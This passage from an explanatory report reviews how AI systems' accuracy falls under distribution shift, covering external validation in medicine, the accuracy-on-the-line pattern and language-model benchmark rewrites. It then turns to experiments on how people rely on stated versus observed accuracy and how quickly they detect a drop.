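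Some models do as well or better on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of AI for an eye cancer, found three studies that used such data. The AUC went from 0.864 to 0.931 in one, from 0.885 to 0.880 in another and from 0.849 to 0.861 in the third. Results for Parkinson's disease are far more mixed in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*. One model that reads brain recordings went from 99.7% accuracy to 99.9% on recordings from another university, while a model based on handwriting and movement fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on a language absent from its training data. The near-perfect results are somewhat suspect, since outside data can contain the same shortcuts as the original data.

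*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* compares internal and external AUC in 82 studies of intensive care models, which mostly use vital signs and laboratory results instead of images. The average change was −0.037, but individual results ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. The review attributes these gains to differences between the training and test patients.

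That explanation fits an experiment in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026). The researchers built prediction models on data from several hospitals and tested each model at a hospital they had held back. In the usual comparison, internal and external results differed at four of the hospitals. When the researchers included only outside patients who resembled those in the development data, the gap shrank or vanished at three of the four. Prediction errors also grew as patients became less similar to the original ones. So the drop at those three hospitals was mostly a covariate shift, and the stated performance still held for patients like those in the development data. At the fourth hospital, matching the patients did not remove the gap, so something else must have changed.

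It's hard to tell from published reviews whether the drop in accuracy is shrinking. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones drifted down. But the two trends come from different sets of studies, and a few harder external tests in recent years could produce the same pattern. Pooled sensitivity was 0.77 on internal data and 0.73 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.81) on external data.

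### Accuracy on the line

A buyer choosing between models may care less about the size of the drop than about whether the best model on the original test is still the best after the shift. For image recognition, the early evidence was encouraging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Every model lost accuracy on them, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each additional point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

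Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity across many more models and datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, and named it in the title of their paper, *Accuracy on the Line*. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on the new data, the points lay close to a straight line. The line is straightest after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point of accuracy is harder to gain:

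Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original test).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64. If *β* is 1 and *α* is −0.5, models that scored 80%, 90% and 95% on the original test would score about 63%, 78% and 87% on the new data. The models with higher original scores lose fewer points, and the ranking stays the same.

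If the relation holds, a buyer who knows *α* and *β* could predict a new model's accuracy in use from its stated accuracy. These values differ for each shift and can be found only by testing several other models on cases from the new setting with known answers. The relation also isn't universal, since Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals.

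### Where the line breaks

Researchers often take the upward line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. If models improved mainly by learning shortcuts, those with higher test scores would do worse on new data, and the line would slope down.

Models that do better on the original test can do worse on the shifted one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments on *Colored MNIST*, a collection of handwritten digits in which the colour gives a misleading hint about the answer. When few of the training labels were wrong, accuracy on the original and shifted tests rose together. When many were wrong and the models trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, the pattern reversed. Stopping the training earlier made the two accuracies rise together again. The paper also reports the reversed pattern in satellite images.

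Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of drawing the line hides such failures. Their NeurIPS paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, uses a method called OODSelect to search the new test sets for groups of cases on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. The method found such groups in widely used benchmarks for distribution shift, and they sometimes made up more than half of the new cases. Models that were the best choice in one setting could be the worst choice for some subgroups in another.

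An average can hide this. Suppose model A scores 85% on the original test and model B scores 90%. In a new hospital, 80% of the patients are of a common kind, for whom A is right 75% of the time and B 82%. For the other 20%, A is right 60% of the time and B only 50%, because B has learned a shortcut that fails on them. Overall accuracy is 72% for A and 75.6% for B, so B is on the line, as expected, and the hospital buys it, even though A would have been more accurate for one patient group that makes up a fifth of the total.

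OODSelect deliberately searches for bad cases, so the size of the groups it finds doesn't indicate how many patients at a typical hospital would be worse off. But its results do undermine the inference that models have no harmful shortcuts when their test accuracy and their average accuracy in a new place fall close to a line. In the same data, test accuracy can predict that average quite well even though higher test accuracy goes with lower accuracy for some of the people there.

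Rankings based on average scores can also fail to hold. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (2025) describes a competition to analyse ultrasound images in which one task was to tell apart four molecular types of breast cancer. The system with the best internal AUC, 0.612, had the biggest drop, to 0.474 on images from another institution. The overall winner of the competition fell from about 0.571 to 0.508. Both outside scores are close to chance, so the new order of the systems means little, but the first system's internal lead did not carry over to the second institution.

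### Language models and the people who use them

Users of language models write the inputs themselves and have to act on the answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. Participants saw no accuracy figure for the models and weren't told whether their answers were right. The scenarios were new but involved well-known conditions, so the main difference from the models' test was in how people described the cases.

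When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, at about 47%, and no worse at choosing the level of care.

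The conversations show that the 60-point gap arose in two stages. Participants typed in only part of the scenario, often leaving out symptoms that mattered, and the models then named a relevant condition roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time. This loss of about 25 points is a shift in inputs, because the patient and the right answer were the same as in the researchers' test but the text that reached the model was different. The other 35 points or so were lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. The model had often listed the right condition alongside some wrong ones, and the participant did not pick it out.

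Some of the missing information is a failure of the conversation as well as of the first message, because a doctor who hears a vague description asks questions. Still, a model that scored 100% on the full scenarios instead of 95% could close only a small part of a 60-point gap. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may get more out of an incomplete description or give advice that is easier to act on. Bean and colleagues also found that neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare.

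### Rewritten questions

The drop can also be measured without users, by changing the benchmark. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark modeled on American medical licensing exams. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer, and kept the 68 questions for which the change made medical sense. A model that can rule out the other options should still answer correctly.

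All of the models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 percentage points, or 6 of the 68 questions, o3-mini lost 16.2 points and Llama 3.3 lost 38.2. The first two reason at length before they answer, and their accuracy fell less. Some of the loss may come from the new format, since it's harder for anyone to rule out every option than to recognise a familiar right answer.

In mathematics, the size of the drop depends on what changes when a problem is rewritten. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from a standard collection in two ways. One version changed details but could still be solved by the original method, while the other looked similar but required a different method. On the second kind, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers found that models sometimes applied a learned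 method without checking that it still suited the problem. This resembles the shortcuts in image recognition, except that the misleading cue is familiar wording.

Models have improved a lot since these two experiments, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to the systems of late 2026. The results also don't prove that the models had merely memorised the benchmarks, since o1-mini still solved most of the problems that needed a new method, which memory alone can't explain.

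### Equal on the index, unequal at work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared current models on a benchmark index and on tasks from its own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch graded the work tasks by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models compared met that standard on any task.

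These figures show that two models can tie on a benchmark and still differ in ways that matter to a particular user. If one model scores 90% on coding and 50% on research writing, and another scores the reverse, an index that weights the two equally gives both 70%. For a firm whose work is four fifths writing and one fifth coding, the first model averages 58% and the second 82%. The figures don't measure a drop from stated accuracy to accuracy in use, because an index score and a grade for a piece of work are on different scales.

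The result is also weaker evidence against benchmarks than it may seem. Both models are near the top of the index, and a measure that separates strong models from weak ones very well can still fail to separate the two strongest, just as Epic's tool for predicting death did worse among patients who were all seriously ill. Testing whether the index predicts performance at work in general would require comparing many models of very different ability on both. Epoch's tasks also come from one AI research organisation, and a law firm or a hospital might find the two models equal, or the order reversed.

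## Whether people hold to the headline figure

When an AI system is less accurate in use than its developer stated, someone who has used it for a while can rely on the stated accuracy, the accuracy she has observed, or something in between. Researchers have studied this choice mainly by telling people one accuracy figure and then having the system perform at another.

### Predicting second dates

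In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited American online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them records of real speed dates. Each record described the two people, what one of them valued in a partner, and how that person had rated the other. Participants predicted whether that person wanted to meet the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

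In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged the same 40 dates and saw the same model predictions. One group received no accuracy figure. The other groups each read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and saw their figure again next to every prediction. The figures were genuine, as the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters. The four models gave identical answers on the 40 dates in the experiment.

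Participants never learned the right answer for any single date. After judging 20 dates, they saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone by design. They then judged the other 20.

The researchers measured reliance in two ways. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the model's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the model's answer. Suppose a participant first disagrees with the model on 8 of 20 dates and switches on 2 of them. Her agreement fraction is 14/20, or 70%, and her switch fraction is 2/8, or 25%. The switch fraction is the better guide to reliance, because someone who happens to think like the model will agree with it without taking its advice.

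Before the feedback screen, participants who had read 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction. After the screen it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. Most of the remaining effect was a difference between people who had read 60% and those who had read 90% or 95%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

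Participants who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored 80%, although the rise in their switch fraction was too small to distinguish from chance. Yin and colleagues think that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model on the first 20 dates. Someone who learns that she got 11 right has good reason to follow a model that got 16, whatever accuracy its developer claimed. But participants saw both scores at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the model's accuracy from the effect of learning their own.

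### Larger gaps between the two figures

In the second experiment, 757 new participants read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model then got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. When it got them all right, people who had read 90% went on following it more than people who had read 60%. When it got 55% right, the two groups no longer differed detectably.

The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90% and observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100%. After the first 20 dates, everyone judged the same 20 further dates with the same predictions, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier stated and observed accuracies. The better the model had done on the first 20 dates, the more often people followed it on the next 20, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure still had an effect, even when the model had scored only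 55%. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference from the second experiment to the wider gap between 50% and 90%. A poor run of 20 cases therefore weakens the effect of a headline figure a good deal but doesn't necessarily remove it.

In the second experiment, one group was given a stated accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 55%, the combination most like a product that fails to perform as advertised. Some participants in that group had scored below 55% themselves. If people judge a model against their own score, these participants should have followed it more after the screen, but their agreement fraction rose by only 1.7 percentage points and their switch fraction fell by 1.2, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that the gap between stated and observed accuracy offset the effect of the comparison. If so, users who discover that a figure was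 exaggerated can end up relying too little on a model that is still better at the task than they are.

### Adding the model's confidence

Many systems attach a *confidence score* to each answer, the model's own estimate of the chance that the answer is right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the speed-dating task with such scores. Its 1,224 participants read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and saw confidence scores that were either all low (0.5 to 0.8) or all high (0.8 to 1). After 20 dates, they learned that the model had been right on 55% or 95% of them. As before, they were not told the correct answers for individual dates. During the second 20 dates, the screen showed the stated and observed accuracy beside every prediction.

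Participants who read a stated accuracy of 60% and those who read 90% often saw output from the same model. The researchers note that this can happen in practice, since a developer can claim different accuracies for a model by testing it on different held-out data.

The table gives the results for the second 20 dates as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

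| Comparison | Belief that a prediction is right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Stated 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Observed 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Confidence scores changed how strongly people said they believed a prediction but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 1, the same scale as the scores, so they may have just started from the number on the screen. Ignoring the scores when deciding may have been reasonable, because confidence clearly correlated with being right for only one of the four models (0.64 over the 40 dates). For the other three, the correlation was below 0.3.

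Observed accuracy affected switching about four times as much as stated accuracy did. A high stated figure increased switching only if the model had done well on the first 20 dates, which agrees with the second experiment by Yin and colleagues.

### When the figure is only moderately high

In the first speed-dating experiment, stated accuracies of 90% and 95% raised reliance. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested a stated accuracy of 75%. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications based on twelve facts, such as income and credit history. Participants decided, saw the system's advice and decided again, with a small bonus for each correct answer. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw the 75% figure, and a third saw the figure with a comparison to the reliability of a five-day weather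 forecast, a COVID vaccine or French trains.

The system was right on seven of the ten applications, close to the stated 75%, and participants got no feedback on their decisions that could have contradicted the figure. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a figure when nothing challenges it. Stating the figure made no detectable difference to reliance. Participants were right on 54% of the loans without it and 55% with it, while copying the system would have made them right on 70%. Those who saw a comparison did worse, at 48%. In a follow-up with 248 people, reliance did not depend on which comparison they saw.

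He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill, and that the comparisons reminded them that the system could fail. They did not measure how participants rated their own skill, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after seeing their own scores. Headline figures may still do harm, because sellers tend to advertise figures like Workado's 98.3%, which are in the range that did change behaviour.

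Participants in the first speed-dating experiment, as He and colleagues point out, agreed with the model on about 75% of final answers when they had no accuracy figure, and on only about 80% when they had read 90% or 95%. A user who can't tell which answers are wrong does best to follow a 90% accurate model every time, rather than 90% of the time, as long as it is more accurate than she is. On yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees with such a model on a random 80% of cases will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time.

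### Automation introduced with the wrong figure

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, examined the same question in two human-factors experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was right 75% of the time. The researchers introduced it as 90%, 75% or 60% reliable.

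At the start, participants expected the automation to be as reliable as they had read. The groups who had read 90% expected too much at first, but after the first day they perceived its reliability about correctly. The groups who had read 60% still underestimated it at the end of both experiments. Use of the automation hardly differed between the groups, and it stayed level or rose as people gained experience.

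This differs from the speed-dating results, where the stated figure did affect how often people followed the advice. This may be because people doing two tasks at once need the help and take it regardless of what they have read about its quality.

People who had read 90% may have corrected their estimates quickly partly because of a second error. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give errors too much weight. This tendency would lower estimates while the inflated 90% figure raised them, and the two effects could roughly cancel out at 75%. For people who had read 60%, both the figure and the tendency would lower estimates, and their estimates did stay too low.

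People's stated trust in a system can also stay the same while their use of it changes. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed participants a probability of rain for each of 20 days, but no headline accuracy. Participants rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, then learned whether it had rained. For one group, the researchers picked the outcomes at random, so the forecasts were worthless. This group reported about as much trust in the system as the others did, but its decisions followed the forecasts less closely than those of a group that saw similar probabilities with real outcomes. Each group had only 30 people, though the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with loans. A company that monitors users' trust by survey could miss such a change.

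### When holding to the figure is reasonable

Rechkemmer and Yin warn that participants may have relied too heavily on a score from only 20 cases. Whether they did depends on how much evidence the stated figure was worth. Suppose a user treats a stated accuracy of 90% as if she had already watched *m* cases and seen the system get 90% of them right. After *n* new cases with *k* correct, her estimate of its accuracy is

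(0.9*m* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*).

Bayes' rule gives this result if her initial belief is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. If the system gets 12 of 20 new cases right, her estimate is 70% for *m* = 10, 85% for *m* = 100 and 89.9% for *m* = 10,000.

The formula shows roughly how much weight, *m*, Rechkemmer and Yin's participants gave to the headline figure. The two stated accuracies were 30 points apart, which moves the estimated accuracy by 0.30*m*/(*m* + 20). The two observed accuracies were 40 points apart, which moves it by 0.40 × 20/(*m* + 20). The first effect divided by the second is 0.30*m*/8. For switching, the measured ratio was 0.19/0.75, or about 0.25, so *m* is about 7. For belief in a prediction, it was 0.27/0.45, or 0.6, so *m* is 16. Participants had read that the figure came from a large data set, but they treated it as worth roughly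 7 to 16 cases. This range is only an order of magnitude, because the calculation assumes that reliance rises in step with estimated accuracy.

If the new dates were like the test dates, that was far too little weight to give the stated figure. The 90% figure in the first experiment by Yin and colleagues came from a test on 500 speed daters. With *m* = 500, a score of 16 out of 20 lowers the estimate only to 89.6%. A 90% accurate model will score 16 or lower about 13% of the time by chance.

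But a large *m* is justified only if the new cases resemble the test cases, and after a distribution shift they don't. Sivesind and Winje tested the model behind Workado's detector on 3,000 research abstracts. Suppose a copywriter sets *m* to 3,000, tries the tool on ten passages she knows came from ChatGPT, and gets five correct verdicts. Using the formula, she would still calculate an accuracy of 98.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the abstracts are poor evidence about marketing copy, so her *m* should have been close to zero.

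Usually a user doesn't know whether her cases resemble the test cases, and a fixed *m* doesn't account for that doubt. Suppose she is 95% sure that they do, and believes the system is 90% accurate if they do and 60% accurate if they don't. A score of 12 out of 20 is about 500 times as likely from a 60% accurate system as from a 90% accurate one. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the cases are similar falls from 95% to about 4%, and her estimate of the system's accuracy falls to about 61%. A score of 16 out of 20 is 2.6 times as likely at 90% as at 60%, so after seeing it she should hold to the headline figure more firmly.

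Participants behaved a little like this user. The stated figure kept some influence after a score of 80% and lost most or all of it after 55%. But they may not have reasoned this way. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch to a model's answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold. If a score of 55% leaves nearly everyone below the threshold, a higher stated figure could still raise belief without changing any decisions. The data give this some support, because the stated figure's effect on switching appeared to depend on a good observed score, while its effect on belief about individual predictions did not.

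How much the accuracy estimate matters depends on how good the user is without help. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on about 54% of the first 20 dates before they saw the model's answers. For someone like that, a model is worth following whether it is 61% or 90% accurate. A specialist who is right 80% of the time should usually follow the 90% model and ignore the 61% one. Experiments with people who are bad at the task therefore provide little evidence about the users whom a wrong headline figure would harm most.

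Users may also neglect whether the test cases resemble their own. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which participants chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes. They mostly went by the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered how relevant the training data were. In terms of the formula, they paid more attention to what would make *m* large than to whether the cases behind it should count.

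### Gaps that experimenters built in

None of these experiments involved a real distribution shift. In the speed-dating studies, a model with a stated accuracy of 90% could score 55% because the researchers chose dates that it got wrong. Those dates came from the same speed-dating study as the rest of the data.

| Experiment | Stated accuracy | System's score in the experiment | How participants could learn the score |
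|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, first | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | summary after 20 cases |
| Yin and colleagues, second | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | summary after 20 cases |
| Yin and colleagues, third | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | summary after 20 cases |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | 60% or 90% | 55% or 95% | summary after 20 cases |
| He and colleagues, main study | none or 75% | 70% | no feedback |
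| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | 60%, 75% or 90% | 75% | use over two or four days |
| Nizri and colleagues | none, only a probability for each case | real or random outcomes | right answer after each case |

Because participants saw identical cases and predictions, any difference in reliance between groups must come from the figures. In a hospital, a change in patients would alter both the difficulty of the cases and the doctors' own accuracy, and nobody could tell which had changed the doctors' reliance.

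The design also leaves out two features of some real shifts that could change how people respond. First, the cases themselves may look unfamiliar, as when a skin tool trained on adults receives photographs of babies. A doctor might then doubt the headline figure before she has seen any errors. Second, the errors may fall mainly on one kind of case, so she could reasonably keep trusting the tool for adults while ignoring it for babies. The speed-dating participants had only one overall score, so they could at best raise or lower their trust in the model as a whole.

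A screen showed the speed-dating participants the model's score, so they didn't have to notice the drop themselves. In the studies by Yin and by Rechkemmer and Yin, participants weighed the stated accuracy against this score rather than their own experience of the predictions. Users of commercial products usually get no such summary, so they will probably hold to the headline figure for longer than these participants did.

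## Whether people can notice the drop

Users who see only a tool's individual answers have to infer any drop in accuracy from them. Even someone who reasons perfectly needs to see enough cases to do that.

### What a perfect observer could notice

Suppose a tool's stated accuracy is 90%, and a user suspects that it is right on only 70% of her cases. She learns the right answer to every case. The tool errs on 10% of cases if the stated accuracy holds and on 30% if her suspicion is correct, so by Bayes' rule each error multiplies the odds of a drop by 0.30/0.10 = 3. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If she starts from even odds, then after *e* errors and *s* correct answers the odds of a drop are

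3ᵉ × 0.78ˢ.

It takes four or five correct answers to offset the evidence of a drop from one error. With two errors in 20 cases, the odds are about 10 to 1 against a drop. With four errors, they are about 1.5 to 1 in favour of a drop, and with six, about 22 to 1.

Logarithms give the average number of cases she needs, because they turn the multiplication into addition. Each error adds ln 3, or 1.099, to the log of the odds, and each correct answer subtracts 0.251. If the tool really is 70% accurate, the average gain per case is

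0.30 × 1.099 − 0.70 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154.

To be 95% sure of the drop, she needs odds of 19 to 1. Since ln 19 is 2.944, that takes about 2.944/0.154 ≈ 19 cases. The true average is a few cases higher, because the last error usually pushes the odds past 19 to 1.

Suppose a user starts at even odds on whether accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% and updates by Bayes' rule. Each error doubles the odds that it has fallen, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.89. If it has fallen, the log odds rise by an average of 0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044 per case, so she needs about 66 cases to become 95% sure. Detecting a drop to 85% takes more than three times as many. Either drop takes twice as many cases to detect if she starts out 95% sure that the stated accuracy holds, because she first has to get back to even odds.

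A doctor who learns the right answer for only one case in ten would have to handle about 190 cases to detect a fall in the tool's accuracy from the stated 90% to 70%, and about 660 to detect a fall to 80%. If she consults the tool twice a week, that would take almost two years for the larger drop and more than six for the smaller one. Over those 190 cases, a tool that is 70% accurate would make about 57 errors, compared with the 19 expected at 90%.

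A real user also doesn't know when the drop began. Suppose the tool performs as stated on her first 100 cases and then falls to 70%. If she weighs all the evidence equally, those first 100 cases leave the odds at roughly 110,000 to 1 against a drop. She then needs about 95 more cases to reach odds of 19 to 1 in favour, compared with 19 cases if she had known when the drop began. She could notice sooner by giving old cases less weight, but if she discounts them too heavily, she will mistake ordinary bad luck for a drop.

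### People who see every outcome

Some experiments come close to these ideal conditions because participants learn the right answer after every case. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, had people classify ships on a surveillance display with the help of an automated aid. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students in three of the group's experiments. After each ship, the students estimated the probability that the aid would classify the next one correctly. The aid's reliability changed partway through without announcement. The ships were of the same kind throughout, so the students couldn't detect the change from the ships.

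On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The latest case had a large effect on their estimates.

In one of the experiments, the students first read that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. It was right on 90% of the first 40 ships, then on 70%, 50% or 30% of the next 40, depending on the group, and on 90% of the last 80. The calculation above is for the fall to 70%, which lasted twice as long as a perfect observer would need to notice it.

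Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each student's estimates, including one in which the student never updates. Among students for whom one model fitted clearly best, the model without updating fitted best for 47% when reliability fell to 70%, for 26% when it fell to 50% and for 4% when it fell to 30%. So after a drop of 20 points, nearly half of these students gave estimates that looked as if they had learned nothing, although they saw every outcome.

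The 47% probably overstates how many people missed the drop. The aid was 90% reliable for 120 of the 160 ships, so a student who kept assuming 90% was right most of the time. The comparison also favours simple models, and a small change in someone's answers is hard to tell from noise. Each group had only about 30 students.

The model that did best overall explains why people can be slow and jumpy at once. It starts from a common learning rule:

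new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate).

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* sets how fast the estimate moves. In the winning model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. She reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case she reports the fast one. In one group, the average values were 0.03 for the slow *α*, 0.35 for the fast *α* and 0.31 for the threshold. Someone with those values who starts at 90% would report 87% after one error, 38% after a second error in a row, and 85% after a correct answer that followed. If she started at 90% and the aid's true accuracy were 70%, her slow estimate would still be about 81% after 19 cases.

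Other studies with feedback found similarly mixed results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust rose as users watched a system perform well but fell immediately after it misled them, and that this fall was associated with worse decisions on the next task. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback, but their trust depended on the automation's initial reliability and did not follow later changes. Their task scores did rise and fall with its reliability.

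A collapse in accuracy ought to be much easier to spot. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues in which one group's AI adviser fell from 80% accuracy to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. A perfect observer who learned the outcomes would need about four cases to detect the drop. The participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change and 20.8% in the five trials after it, about the same as the AI's accuracy. In the last five trials they recovered to 32.8%. Only 4 of the 48 people Liu could score individually got back to 90% of their earlier performance.

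The moves participants picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so the loss came from following the AI. Liu doesn't report whether participants saw an accuracy figure or learned which moves were right, so the slow recovery could be due to missing feedback as much as slow learning. Ten trials is also a short span for judging how far people would eventually recover.

### The same advice without feedback

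An experiment has to vary the feedback to separate those two explanations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the share of people who adopted its answer measures their reliance.

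Participants saw no accuracy figure, although their instructions said the advisor might not always be correct. Some learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not.

| Experiment | Right answers shown | Advisor had always been right | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
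| 3 (conversations only) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (language model only) | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback relied on the advisor more if it had a good record. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, and the 10-point gap in favour of the bad advisor in Experiment 3 could easily be chance. Experiment 3 is the best test because the researchers assigned feedback at random and used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Reliance was much higher in Experiments 1 and 2 because they used questions that participants felt unsure about.

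Experiment 3 also included groups who received a one-line message naming an answer, with no argument. With feedback, 25% followed this hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Feedback therefore matters even when the advice comes without an argument.

Feedback did not make people fully cautious. In Experiment 1, 61% still adopted the answer of an advisor that had just been wrong four times out of four, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. A 90% accurate advisor would get all four wrong about once in 10,000 sets of four. People also relied heavily on the language model before it had any record. On the first question of Experiment 4, 83% of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust and lose it when they see errors.

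People without feedback did notice some difference between true and false arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they gave in to 81% of true arguments that contradicted them and 48% of false ones. But those who had resisted the false arguments were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. In Experiment 2, participants relied about equally on the advisor that had always been right and the one that had never been right, yet in a survey afterwards they said the first had been wrong less often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

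The advisors were wrong because the researchers told them to be, so these experiments test the effect of feedback, not of distribution shift. A model told to defend a false answer may be more convincing than a tool that makes mistakes without being told to, which would make its errors harder to notice than those in a real shift. But an advisor that is wrong every time is much easier to catch than one whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%. Participants also had no money at stake, and most were undergraduates who used the advisor only once.

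### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who never learn the right answers may judge a model by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with the speed-dating task. In their first experiment, 301 people judged 20 dates that a pilot study had shown most people feel sure about. The researchers varied how often the model matched the majority's answer on these dates (40%, 70% or 100%, depending on the group) but kept its accuracy at 70%. Participants saw no accuracy figure and no outcomes, and the dates all came from the same collection. Each group then judged ten harder dates with identical model predictions.

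People relied on the model more for the hard dates when it had agreed with them more often on the easy-looking ones. Those in the highest-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than those in the lowest-agreement group, by 0.49 standard deviations. The highest-agreement group also believed that the model was more accurate. The pattern appeared both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

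In a second experiment, 466 people saw the model's overall score on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. Their reliance then depended on that score, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect. People seem to use agreement to judge a model only when they have no better information.

How good a substitute it is depends on the user's own skill. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the tool is right with probability *a*, the user is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

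*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

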